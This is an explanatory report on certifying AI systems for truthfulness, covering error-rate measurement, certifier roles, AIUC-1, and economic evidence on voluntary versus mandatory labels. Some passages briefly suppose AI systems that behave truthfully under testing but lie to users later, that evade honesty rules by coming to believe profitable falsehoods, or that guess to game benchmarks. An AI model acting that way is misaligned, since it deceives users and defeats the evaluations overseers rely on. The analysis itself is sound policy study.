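# Voluntary truthfulness labels versus mandatory certification of AI systems

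## What a truthfulness certificate is, and five ways to make it binding

A truthfulness certificate is an independent body's statement that an AI system makes false claims no more often than a stated limit. It would apply to language models and the products companies build on them, such as chatbots, search assistants and sales agents. Users cannot check most of what they read from these products, and one model may hold millions of conversations. A certificate would give users, regulators and companies choosing a supplier a tested figure to go by.

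*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) worked out most of the concepts behind truthfulness certificates but left open how binding a certificate should be. A government could make certification optional, forbid the sale of uncertified systems, or choose something in between. This choice is separate from the design of the test, since the same measurement with the same limit can be used for an optional label or a legal ban.

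### Truthful, honest and negligent

Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it makes only true statements, and honest if it states only what it believes. Since no system that makes many statements is always right, they also call a system truthful if it only rarely states falsehoods. An examiner checks truthfulness by comparing the system's statements with the facts, and honesty by looking inside the system.

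Evans and colleagues base their standards on truthfulness rather than honesty mainly because a machine's beliefs are hard to read. A developer who wanted room to deceive could build a system so opaque that it would be unclear what counted as its beliefs, and no examiner could then show that it was dishonest. They also compare a large system, with its separate parts, to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false. The company has arguably lied even though the spokesperson has not. An honesty rule can also have a perverse effect, because a system trained both to be honest and to state a profitable falsehood can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. A truthfulness rule closes these gaps, but it requires somebody to decide what is true, which creates a risk of political capture.

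Consumer Reports makes a similar distinction in its principles for AI financial products. *Reliability and Operational Integrity* covers factual accuracy, while a separate principle on honesty covers how well a product withstands pressure from a user to change its answer.

Evans and colleagues aim their standard at negligent falsehoods, which are statements that contemporary AI systems should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. This avoids unfairly penalising a system for an error that no system could have avoided. In their example, an AI system that sells hats claims that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the UVB band. The claim is negligent if almost every comparable system would give a more accurate answer about the same hats or say that it did not know, regardless of why the system made the claim. They also describe a second method, in which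 human evaluators and a benchmark group of AI systems each score a statement for accuracy, and the statement counts as negligent if both scores fall below a threshold.

Both methods tie the standard to the state of the art, so a certificate based on either one needs an expiry date. A model that passed two years ago could fail today without any change in its output, because newer models don't make the same mistakes.

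The definition does not require anyone to settle every controversy. On whether minimum wages reduce employment, for example, Evans and colleagues would treat an unqualified claim either way as negligent but allow a suitably hedged one. A system could exploit this by hedging everything, and one that never says anything would count as perfectly truthful, so an examiner also has to test usefulness.

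### Testing a system and judging a statement

Certifiers examine a whole system before its release. Adjudicators decide later, usually in response to a complaint, whether a particular statement broke the standard. Certifiers need full access to the system and some guarantee that the developer will release the same system they examined. Adjudicators need records of what the system said and in what context, and the power to punish violations.

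A certifier's test questions may not resemble what real users ask, and if automated testers stand in for people, a system could be truthful during the test and lie to humans later. Adjudication deals with real conversations, but only after a falsehood has reached someone. Evans and colleagues think combining certification and adjudication might be attractive. They suggest, for example, searching each system's first few hundred conversations after launch for falsehoods, where users consent.

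To illustrate the measurement problem, suppose that five hypothetical models, A to E, make 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 negligent falsehoods per 1,000 factual claims. A person who reads 50 factual claims a day would meet a negligent falsehood from Model A about once in 20 days, and from Model E on most days. They would probably notice few of them, because they were asking about things they didn't already know.

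An examiner does better, but needs a large sample. If errors are independent, Model A has a 37% chance of getting through a test of 1,000 claims without a single negligent falsehood, and Model B has a 14% chance. With 10,000 claims, Model A would typically show between 4 and 16 falsehoods and Model B between 11 and 29, so the ranges still overlap. Model E would stand out clearly, with around 160. Ranking two good models therefore takes a much larger sample than picking out a bad one. Evans and colleagues likewise say that testing a system that errs once in 1,000 inputs would take thousands of inputs at the very least, and that examiners would have to automate part of the work.

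The unit of counting matters too. Evans and colleagues mention falsehoods per claim, per word, per question and per conversation, and warn that a developer can game a per-claim rate by padding answers with obvious truths. They also want severe falsehoods to count more than slight ones. One of their formulas gives each claim a weight of (1 − accuracy)^*a*, where accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and a higher *a* makes partial falsehoods count less relative to flat ones. If *a* is 1, two half-truths with an accuracy of 0.5 count as much as one flat falsehood, and if *a* is 3, it takes eight. The five-model example ignores severity and counts negligent falsehoods per 1,000 claims.

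### Who does what, and how certificates fail

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) draws on management research to describe how certification works in general. The applicant controls the product and seeks the certificate. The assessor examines the product, the certifier issues the certificate, and the audience is whoever relies on it. One organisation can fill several roles. An applicant that certifies its own product has a conflict of interest, which audits and legal liability can reduce.

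They argue that certification is most useful for what they call credence attributes, which outsiders can identify only through repeated observation or at great cost. Truthfulness fits this description well because a user learns very little about a model's error rate from one conversation, but an organisation that collects thousands of answers can estimate it.

They describe two ways certification can fail. In the first, which they call symbol-substance decoupling, the mark does not match the product. Model D might earn a certificate because its developer submitted a more cautious version for testing, or Model B might fail because of a bad sample. In the second, means-ends decoupling, the product meets the criteria but the criteria do not serve the goal, as when a developer lowers the falsehood rate with padding and endless caveats. To prevent the first failure, they recommend repeated assessment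 by independent assessors who gather their own evidence. The second is harder to fix, because a stricter examiner would only enforce the wrong criteria more strictly. Either failure does more harm as the certificate becomes more binding. An error that would deny Model B a badge under an optional label would shut it out of the market if the test were for a licence.

AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, shows how one company can hold several of these roles. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reports that AIUC writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificate makes available. Separate auditors, including the British standards organisation BSI, review evidence and documents. The applicant picks its auditor and decides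 which agent the certificate will cover. Zeltser compares the arrangement to the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would fall on their own insurance business. This is a reasonable answer for insured losses, but many falsehoods never lead to an insurance claim.

### What exists at the end of 2026

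No organisation appears to offer a certificate for truthfulness as such. AIUC-1 is the closest. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* sets out the January 2026 version, which has 49 controls. One requires safeguards against hallucinated or factually incorrect outputs, and another requires third parties to test for hallucinations at least every three months. Neither sets a maximum rate for these errors. A buyer can therefore learn that a third party tested the agent, but not that its rate of false statements is below a given limit.

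Other schemes are broader. Know Center (2026), an Austrian research centre, awards a general "Trustworthy AI" certificate that covers quality, transparency and responsible use. In July 2026, the South Korean telecoms company KT obtained a voluntary certificate for its language model Mideum K 2.5 Pro under a scheme that evaluates governance and overall trustworthiness (Yun, 2026, *KTCorporation Obtains Reliability Certification for Super-Large AI ‘Mideum K 2.5 Pro’*). UL Solutions' *AI Marketing Claim Verification* does check claims, but it covers a manufacturer's claims about an AI product rather than the product's own output.

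A certificate for a single property is clearly feasible, since Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* covers only whether a developer had the rights to its training data. Outsiders can also measure false claims and compare products without developers applying for anything. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard tested 11 leading chatbots in January 2026 on ten false claims circulating about topics in the news, and found that they repeated such claims more than 28% of the time. That figure doesn't estimate how often the chatbots err in ordinary use, because NewsGuard chose topics on which falsehoods were already spreading. Nobody has yet combined a measured rate of false claims with a limit on that rate and a mark that depends on staying within the limit.

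China came close to imposing a legal duty of truth without a certificate. A 2023 draft of the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* stated that generated content "shall be true and accurate". Under the final text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), providers need only take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability. A later national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), requires at least 90% of sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed safety risks. Its accuracy clause requires technical measures to reduce erroneous content but sets no numerical threshold.

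### Optional and mandatory standards

Evans and colleagues sketch two arrangements. In the optional one, an evaluation body offers certificates, and developers who pass may display them to users. The same body might also hear complaints about certified systems and revoke certificates. This arrangement relies on customers wanting truthful systems enough to look for the certificate.

A mandatory standard applies by default to every system in some domain, so people there can rely on what they read without inspecting certificates. The domain may be a country, an app store whose owner admits only certified systems, or a single industry or use, such as AI sales agents in the travel business. Even a nationwide rule would presumably have exceptions, such as for researchers who build untruthful systems to study them. Evans and colleagues think that broader domains could bring greater benefits, but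 with a correspondingly larger risk of harmful overregulation. For other kinds of certification, Cihon and colleagues report higher compliance under mandatory programmes, while some studies find voluntary ones more cost-effective.

How easily truthfulness standards can be upheld depends heavily on how many capable systems there are. If there are few, a regulator needs to reach only the few companies that control them, and social norms or market pressure can influence those companies too. If there are many, some developers will not share the norms. Buyers who compare products on dozens of features may overlook truthfulness, some customers will pay for systems that lie, and a national law may not reach a developer abroad. Evans and colleagues expected few capable systems at first and many later, because other groups often replicate or openly release the best results within months. They saw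 walled gardens such as app stores as one way to maintain standards once there are many systems. By 2026 both situations exist at once. NewsGuard could cover the leading chatbots with a list of 11, from 11 companies, but anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its trained parameters.

Whether voluntary or mandatory, certification also requires somebody to treat certified systems differently from uncertified ones, which Evans and colleagues list as one of its key conditions. Otherwise a developer gains nothing by passing.

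### Five degrees of obligation

The options vary in who treats certified systems differently from uncertified ones, and how harshly. "Optional" and "mandatory" are too coarse to capture this variation, so it helps to distinguish five degrees of obligation.

A voluntary label is a mark that developers may choose to seek and display. Energy Star, the US label for energy-efficient appliances, works this way, and *Market Development* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, discusses it as a precedent for AI. Any difference in how labeled and unlabeled systems are treated comes from customers.

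A protected claim is a word or mark that the law reserves for certified products, though nobody has to use it. For example, a farmer may grow vegetables by any lawful method but needs certification to sell them as "organic" (small producers are often exempt).

Compulsory disclosure requires every developer to publish a measured score or grade but sets no minimum. Nutrition tables on packaged food work the same way, since the manufacturer must state the sugar content however high it is.

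A purchase condition is a requirement that a buyer sets for what it will buy. For example, a town council might require a sustainable-forestry certificate for the timber in its park benches. The sawmill can still sell uncertified timber to other buyers.

A deployment licence makes it illegal to offer a system before it has a certificate. Similarly, a company must win approval before it can sell a new drug. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) describes mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing, and says that requiring it for all AI systems would be impractical because AI may end up in nearly every product. The agency also reports a worry that licensing would favour established companies over newcomers.

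The table applies each option to the five invented models, with a limit of 4 negligent falsehoods per 1,000 claims and accurate tests.

| Degree of obligation | Models A, B and C (1, 2 and 4 per 1,000) | Models D and E (8 and 16 per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary label | May show the mark if their developers apply | Stay on sale without the mark |
| Protected claim | May use the word "truthful" once certified | Stay on sale but may not use the word |
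| Compulsory disclosure | Developers publish 1, 2 and 4 | Developers publish 8 and 16; both stay on sale |
| Purchase condition | May sell to that buyer once certified | Lose that buyer and keep the others |
| Deployment licence | May launch once certified | May not launch |

The order is only roughly one of severity. Compulsory disclosure applies to every developer but keeps no model off the market, while a national government's purchase condition could shut Model D out of much of its market even though it legally binds no developer. A compulsory mark also doesn't guarantee an independent test. Cihon and colleagues give the CE mark, which many products need for sale in the European Union, as an example of mandatory certification, but manufacturers certify low-risk products themselves.

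Compulsory disclosure is also the only one of the five that requires a published figure for every model. Under a voluntary label, Model C's developer might skip the test to save money, and a customer who saw no mark could not tell Model C from Model E.

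## Predicting who will certify when nobody has to

Whether Model C's developer can safely skip the test depends on what buyers assume about a product with no mark. If they assume the worst, the developer loses sales and has a reason to pay for a certificate, but it loses little if they assume the product is average. Two standard results in economics lead to opposite predictions here, because one assumes that sellers can't prove the quality of their products and the other assumes that they can.

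### Sellers who cannot prove their quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars as his main example. An owner knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon"), but a buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. Many owners of good cars then don't sell. The average quality of the cars on offer falls, so buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

In Akerlof's numerical version, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car could sell at a price that suits both. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5, and buyers will pay 0.75 for it. At a price of 0.75, the average falls to 0.375, and buyers will pay about 0.56. Whatever the price, buyers will pay only three quarters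 of it, so nobody trades. Akerlof concludes that dishonest sellers do more harm than taking buyers' money, because they also drive honest sellers out of business.

The same problem can arise with the five invented models. Suppose a buyer values a model at 100, minus 5 for each negligent falsehood per 1,000 claims. Models A to E are then worth 95, 90, 80, 60 and 20. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay the average, 69, for any of them.

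Suppose Model D's developer could cut the model's falsehoods from 8 to 4 at a cost of 10 per sale. The improved model would be worth 20 more to its users. But buyers still can't pick it out, so the price of every model rises from 69 to 73. Model D's developer is 6 worse off per sale, while the other four developers each gain 4 without doing anything. A car owner in this position keeps the car, but an AI developer can change its product, so it may stop paying for accuracy.

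### Sellers who can prove it for free

In 1981 Grossman and Milgrom each showed that sellers will voluntarily disclose their quality if they can prove it at no cost. The best seller discloses to stand apart from the rest, then the next best has the same reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews this result, which economists call unravelling.

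Suppose that certificates are free and state a model's exact rate of falsehoods, and that buyers value each uncertified model at the average for the uncertified group. Model A's developer certifies because it can get 95 with a certificate and only 69 without one. The other four models average 62.5, so Model B's developer certifies to get 90. The remaining three average 53.3, so Model C's developer certifies to get 80. Model D's developer then certifies to get 60 instead of 40. Only Model E is left, so buyers can work out that it is worth 20. Since they already know the quality of all five models, a law requiring Model E to certify would add expense without giving them new information.

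Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind this result, several of them strong. Quality must lie on a single scale, and all buyers must want more of it. Sellers must know their own quality and be able to disclose it for free, without worrying about how rivals will react. Buyers must know how much quality varies across the market and draw the right conclusion from a seller's silence. Nearly all of these assumptions are doubtful for AI products. Two, free disclosure and sceptical buyers, are easy to relax in the example.

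### What happens when a certificate costs money

When disclosure is costly, only sellers above some quality threshold disclose, as Grossman and Hart showed in 1980 and Jovanovic in 1982. Suppose a certificate costs the developer 25 per sale and no model has one yet.

| Certified so far | Price of an uncertified model | What the next developer would keep after paying 25 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
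| None | 69 | A: 70 | Certifies |
| A | 62.5 | B: 65 | Certifies |
| A and B | 53.3 | C: 55 | Certifies |
| A, B and C | 40 | D: 35 | Stays silent |

The process stops with three models certified. Models D and E both sell for 40, although one makes twice as many false claims as the other.

A different starting point gives a different result. Suppose all five models have certificates, perhaps because a compulsory scheme has just ended, and buyers assume the worst of any model without one. Model E's developer drops its certificate, since it keeps 20 without one and would lose 5 with one. Model D's developer keeps its certificate, since it earns 35 with one and would get only 20 without. Four models stay certified, and this outcome is stable as long as buyers value an uncertified model at 20. The models and the cost are the same as before, but buyers' beliefs about uncertified models have changed.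 In this example, a temporary mandate could therefore have a lasting effect, and so could a campaign that taught buyers to distrust unlabelled models.

The first step can also easily fail. At a cost of 27, Model A's developer would keep 68 with a certificate and 69 without, so no developer would certify. A subsidy of 2 per sale for Model A alone would be enough to get both A and B certified.

It is less clear that certification does any good here. When a certificate costs 25, Model A's developer ends up with 70 instead of 69, and the other four developers end up with less than before. Buyers still pay 345 in total for one of each model, but 75 of that now goes to certificates. If the models stay the same and people buy the same ones, certificates only change who gets the money. This is the logic behind Jovanovic's finding that compulsory disclosure is excessive when cost is the only reason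 not to disclose.

Certification brings a benefit when it changes what someone does. When nobody could certify, Model D's developer lost 6 per sale by improving its model. With certificates available, it can pay 10 for the improvement and 25 for the certificate, sell at 80 and keep 45, compared with 40 if it stays silent. Buyers may also switch to models that suit them better.

Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show that costly certification can also reduce overall welfare, because it lowers the average quality of uncertified goods and can push some good producers out. If Model D cost 50 per sale to supply, its developer would leave the market when the price fell to 40, even though buyers would value the model at 60 if they knew its quality.

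### What happens when buyers misread silence

So far every buyer has drawn the right conclusion from a missing certificate. Suppose instead that three quarters of buyers ignore its absence and still value an uncertified model at 69, while the other quarter stay sceptical. The certificate still costs 25.

Model A's developer certifies as before. The sceptical buyers now value an uncertified model at 62.5 and the rest still pay 69, so an uncertified model brings in about 67.4 on average. Model B's developer would keep only 65 with a certificate, so it does not certify, and neither do the developers of lower-ranked models. The only stable outcome is that Model A alone is certified.

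Even free certificates wouldn't reveal everything to these buyers. The developers of Models A, B and C would certify, but Model D's developer would get 61.75 on average by staying silent and 60 by telling the truth. Lowering the price of the test is therefore only a partial remedy, and predictions about AI certification depend heavily on how real buyers treat silence.

### How people treat silence in practice

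Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested voluntary disclosure in a laboratory. One participant had private information and could disclose it or keep quiet, and a second participant then had to act with or without it. The informed participants disclosed good news and withheld bad news. They withheld more when they expected the other person to be trusting, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many of the second participants were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

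That last condition matters for truthfulness because a chatbot user who believes a false answer may never find out, whereas a diner who gets food poisoning has at least some feedback on the restaurant. There is therefore little reason to expect chatbot users to become more suspicious with experience.

Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, found a similar pattern in salad dressings, using labels and supermarket scanner data from before and after the US Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made nutrition labels compulsory. While labels were optional, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the fattier dressings did not. Unravelling predicts this pattern, but it stopped partway, and the unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat content, much as Models D and E differ while selling at the same price. The fattest of them lost a significant share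 of their sales once labels became compulsory.

Cost probably doesn't explain why some producers didn't label their dressings, since Mathios describes this as a market with cheap and credible ways to disclose. The fall in sales doesn't prove that shoppers were naive, because a rational shopper who knew only the average fat content of unlabelled dressings would also have avoided the fattest ones after learning which they were. Either way, voluntary labels had left out information that changed what people bought.

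Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County allow a direct comparison of voluntary and mandatory disclosure. In December 1997, after a television report showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, the county ordered restaurants to display their grades. From January 1998, inspectors issued a card at every inspection, with an A for a score of at least 90 out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. But each city in the county could decide whether to adopt the display rule, and some took months. Until a city adopted the rule, its restaurants could choose whether to put the card in the window.

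Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used inspection and tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Hygiene scores rose by 4.40 points where restaurants had to display their grades and by 3.25 where display was voluntary. This suggests that an official grade in a standard format achieves most of the effect without compulsion. However, restaurants in the voluntary cities may have been preparing for a mandatory rule they expected soon. Jin and Leslie don't treat the result as strong evidence for or against unravelling.

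The revenue figures are less favourable to voluntary display. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% for A-grade restaurants and 0.7% for B-grade ones, and fell by 1% for C-grade ones. Under voluntary display, A-grade restaurants gained only 3.3%, and the results for lower grades were statistically indistinguishable from theirs. Jin and Leslie suggest that news coverage had led diners to think display was compulsory everywhere and to assume, when they saw no card, that the inspector hadn't come yet. A B-grade restaurant could therefore hide its card and pass for an A. Early in an AI labelling scheme, buyers could easily make the same mistake about a model with no mark.

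Some of the scores may be inflated. After the grade cards were introduced, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie think inspectors probably overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. An examiner of AI systems would face the same temptation with a model just over the limit.

In their best-known finding, Jin and Leslie estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% where restaurants had to display their hygiene grades and by 13% where display was voluntary. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital records from five years to 26, added other data on reported illnesses, and concluded that the finding does not hold up. A large salmonella outbreak, traced mainly to a single egg ranch, had struck southern California and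 was fading just as the grade cards were introduced. Salmonella cases fell by about 20% in Los Angeles County in 1998, but by about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading, they found nearly the same "effect".

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They report a pronounced fall compared with central and northern California but an insignificant one compared with the rest of southern California, and suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That is possible, but the outbreak explains both this pattern and why the decline began years before the cards. The health finding therefore only weakly supports any labelling policy. Ho and colleagues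 did not re-examine the scores or the revenue, and they give no reason to doubt them.

Later evidence from Arizona shows another way for unravelling to fail. Maricopa County introduced voluntary hygiene grades for restaurants in 2011, and *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson and colleagues, found that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Some of the restaurants that didn't post were among the best. *Incomplete Disclosure* favours the explanation that weaker A-grade and better B-grade restaurants posted their grades to stand out, while the strongest A-grade restaurants didn't, to show that they had no need to. A famous AI developer might skip a certificate for the same reason. This would make a missing certificate harder to interpret, so bad models without one would look less suspicious.

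### What an AI developer would gain

The most obvious reward for certification is being able to charge a higher price, but many people use chatbots for free. Certification can earn a company money from those users only if it attracts more of them or leads some to subscribe.

Business customers are a more promising source of demand for certification. A company whose 1,000 employees each read 50 factual claims a day would encounter about 50 negligent falsehoods a day from Model A and about 800 from Model E. Such a company has a reason to ask for the error rate and can assign someone to compare suppliers. Cihon and colleagues note that voluntary certification can succeed where customers, such as corporate buyers, value what it certifies. They add that governments can strengthen the incentive through liability law or tax credits.

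Cheaper insurance is another possible reward. AIUC already sells cover that depends on its own certificate, and an insurer that pays for errors has a reason to charge less to cover a model that makes fewer of them. A certificate could also lower a developer's legal liability if courts accepted it as evidence of reasonable care. An opinion article on ProMarket, a site run by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argues for a voluntary AI rating system and predicts that rated developers would reduce their liability risk and probably earn more, especially from parents looking for reliable products. It gives no data for either prediction.

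The article also describes a settlement between the Texas attorney general and the Dallas company Pieces Technology, following an investigation into whether the company's generative AI tool was as accurate as it said. A company presumably advertises accuracy because it expects customers to care. But an unproven claim costs much less than a certificate, and if buyers believe the claim, the certificate adds little. Legal action against exaggerated claims therefore makes honest certification more valuable.

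### What holds developers back

A developer may avoid voluntary testing because a poor score, even if kept private, could surface in a lawsuit as proof that it knew about the problem. Dranove and Jin cite work suggesting that a seller with a high score may also withhold it, for fear of having to publish a lower one later. AI developers replace their models often, so a certificate for one version would draw attention to any later version that lacked one.

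Publishing a good score can also alarm customers. Dranove and Jin point out that cigarette makers were reluctant to disclose long-term harm even if their own brands were less harmful, because the information would hurt the whole industry. Model A's certificate would show one negligent falsehood per 1,000 claims. A customer who had assumed there were none would learn that even the best product on the market is less truthful than they thought.

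Competition can also discourage disclosure. Dranove and Jin describe a model by Board in which two competing firms may both withhold information even when disclosure is free, because disclosing would intensify price competition and lose them more than they gained. The market for leading AI models has more than two firms, but few enough that each can consider how the others will respond.

Users also want things other than truthfulness from a chatbot. Those who can't check an answer may judge it by its tone, and may prefer confidence to hedging, or agreement to correction. Developers who train models on users' ratings will tend to reinforce whatever users like. In the example, cutting falsehoods from 8 to 4 makes a model worth 20 more to an informed buyer. If the extra caution also made the answers less pleasant, and that lowered the model's value by 20, the developer would gain nothing even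 from a perfect certificate.

Common ways of scoring models add to the problem. Many tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Suppose a model knows the answers to 800 of 1,000 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 800 with no false statements if it admits ignorance when unsure, but about 850 with about 150 false statements if it guesses. A developer competing for a place on a leaderboard would choose the guessing model. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer would remove the advantage, since the 150 errors would cancel the 50 points gained from lucky guesses. Dranove and Jin describe a related risk with compulsory disclosure, that firms will invest in the aspects of quality they have to publish and cut back on the others.

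Certification also costs small developers more per customer, because most of the work of testing a model is the same however many customers it has. If a certificate cost $250,000, it would add $25 per sale for a developer with 10,000 customers and 25 cents for one with a million. The ProMarket article puts the average start-up's operating budget at $55,000 a month, though the figure comes from a complaint about conflicting state laws, not certificates. Cihon and colleagues cite studies in which companies with higher revenues were more likely to put a certificate's requirements into practice, because they had the resources. If small developers don't certify because they can't afford the test, buyers would be wrong to treat the missing certificate as a sign of poor quality.

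The certifier's own interests may also keep some sellers from certifying. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) compares the certificate a profit-seeking certifier would design with the one a regulator would choose to maximize market transparency. Under the certifier's design, only some sellers learn their own quality, and buyers get only partial information. The regulator would choose a less precise certificate, because more sellers would apply for it and buyers would learn more overall.

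A vaguer certificate can attract more applicants, as the five models show. With a certificate that states Model D's exact rate, its developer receives 60, or 35 after the fee of 25. If Models A to D all had a simple pass for 8 or fewer falsehoods, the pass would be worth 81.25 to buyers, and Model D's developer would keep 56.25 after the fee. Model A's developer would earn less than with an exact score and might prefer a certifier that offered one.

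### Whether labels change what people choose

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed a representative sample of 302 in Switzerland. They asked about low-stakes uses of AI, such as route planning and music recommendations, and high-stakes ones, such as medical diagnosis and loan approval. Participants rated their trust in the AI and their willingness to use it before and after they saw a certification label. The label raised both ratings, more so for the high-stakes uses.

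This is encouraging for voluntary labels, but it supports only weak predictions about truthfulness certificates. The study used an existing Swiss label for digital services in general, with 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Participants said what they would be willing to do, but did not pay for anything or choose between rival products. The study also measured how people respond to seeing a label, while unravelling depends on how they respond when a label is missing.

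The interviews suggest some demand for a measured error rate. One participant wanted the label to show that an AI had been right 99% of the time rather than 80%. But another complained that there were now 20 organic labels and that shoppers could hardly tell them apart, and a third often didn't read such information at all. If a general label raises trust among people who don't read the criteria, a developer may do just as well with an easy label as with a demanding one.

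There is much less evidence on actual choices. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tracked whether companies or consumers switch models when they learn about factual error rates. The leading chatbots that NewsGuard tested are popular and often repeated false claims about the news, but their users may not have known this or may have had no better alternative. AIUC-1 may be better evidence. AIUC designed the certificate to reassure business customers, and it sets no maximum hallucination rate, so those customers have presumably not yet insisted on one.

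### Which developers are likely to certify

Large developers that sell accurate models to businesses are the most likely to volunteer, especially if the models are for uses where mistakes are expensive. They can spread the cost of certification over many sales, and their customers have the most reason to ask why a certificate is missing. Small developers, developers of moderately accurate models, and companies that mainly serve the public have much less reason to apply.

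Certification rates could differ widely between these markets. Suppose the five models sell to businesses that are all suspicious of uncertified models, and that a certificate costs only 5 per sale because each contract is large. Model D's developer would keep 55 with a certificate and get 40 without, so four developers would certify and buyers could identify the fifth model. If the same models sell to the public at a cost of 25 per sale, and three quarters of users ignore a missing certificate, only Model A's developer would certify. Businesses would learn nothing new from compulsory disclosure, but the public would get its first figures for four of the five models.

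## Running a label: what energy labels show

Governments have run energy labels for about 50 years and have tried most of the designs that a truthfulness label could take. The United States uses two. The EnergyGuide label is compulsory on major appliances and gives their estimated yearly running cost, while the Energy Star mark is optional and pass-or-fail. The European Union's compulsory label grades appliances from A to G.

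| Label | Display | What a shopper sees | Who supplies the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Star | Optional | A mark on products that meet a threshold | Manufacturers, with outside testing for some products |
| EnergyGuide | Compulsory | An estimated yearly energy cost | Manufacturers |
| EU energy label | Compulsory | A grade from A to G | Manufacturers and importers, with checks by national authorities |

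Both governments also ban the least efficient appliances under separate minimum standards, so none of these labels has ever been the only measure against the worst products.

### A pass mark or a grade

Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, examined the full-size refrigerators on sale in the US from 2003 to 2010. Most models either just met the legal minimum for efficiency or just met the Energy Star threshold. Few models went beyond the threshold unless the government had announced a stricter one. Each manufacturer tended to sell both kinds, so the pattern did not come from some firms making more efficient refrigerators than others.

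The five invented models show why a pass mark has this effect. Suppose certificates are free, the limit is 4 negligent falsehoods per 1,000 claims, and buyers learn only whether a model passed. Models A, B and C pass and sell for their average value of 88.3, while Models D and E sell for 40. Model D's developer has a strong incentive to cut its rate from 8 to 4, because doing so would cost 10 per sale but raise the price from 40 to 86.25.

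Developers have much less reason to go further. Suppose Model C's developer could cut its rate from 4 to 2 at a cost of 5 per sale. Users would gain 10, but the price of a certified model would rise by only 3.3, so the developer would lose money. Model A's developer even has a reason to let its model get worse. If its rate rose from 1 to 4, its price would fall by only 5, although the model would be worth 15 less to users.

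A graded label fixes most of this. Suppose a model gets five stars for a rate of 1 or less, four stars for up to 2, three for up to 4, two for up to 8 and one for anything higher. Model C's developer now gains 10 by spending 5. Models may still cluster at the edge of each grade, but the next grade is never far away.

Grades need a more accurate test, though. Model A is on the five-star boundary, and in a test of 10,000 claims it has only a 58% chance of staying within the 10 falsehoods that five stars allow. A pass mark has the same problem at its one boundary, where Model C would fail about 46% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a developer would need an actual rate of about 3.1 falsehoods per 1,000 claims. With a test of 100,000 claims, 3.7 would be enough. AI models would therefore probably cluster a little inside the limit, and a larger test would let them sit closer to it.

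### How shoppers use the mark

Shoppers pay extra for the Energy Star mark, even though it gives them no information that they couldn't get from the EnergyGuide label on the same appliance. Houde found that certified refrigerators cost 1% to 6% more than they would without the mark, and estimated that buyers valued the mark itself at $16 to $75.

Buyers differ widely around these averages. Houde (2018) divided refrigerator buyers into three groups in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*. The most sophisticated buyers used the EnergyGuide figures and their local energy costs, and ignored Energy Star. A second group relied on Energy Star instead of the figures, and was willing to pay far more for the mark than the energy savings were worth. The third group, a large share of buyers, ignored energy use. Houde concluded that a simple mark helps some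 people to consider energy use but may discourage others from working through the more accurate figures.

A truthfulness mark could lead to similar overvaluation. Somebody who reads 50 factual claims a day from Model C would meet a negligent falsehood about once every five days. If they stopped checking claims because of the mark, they could end up believing more falsehoods than before. Printing the measured rate beside the mark would help careful readers, but Houde's evidence suggests that many people would look only at the mark.

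### One figure for everybody

EnergyGuide has a different weakness. Its running costs assume national average prices and usage, but a medium-sized room air conditioner costs about $28 a year to run in Washington state and $316 in Florida. In *Does Better Information Lead to Better Choices?*, Davis and Metcalf (2014) tested whether local figures would help. In an online experiment, 2,440 adults each made three hypothetical purchases, each time choosing among three air conditioners that differed only in price and yearly energy cost. Some saw costs based on national averages, and the others saw costs for their own state.

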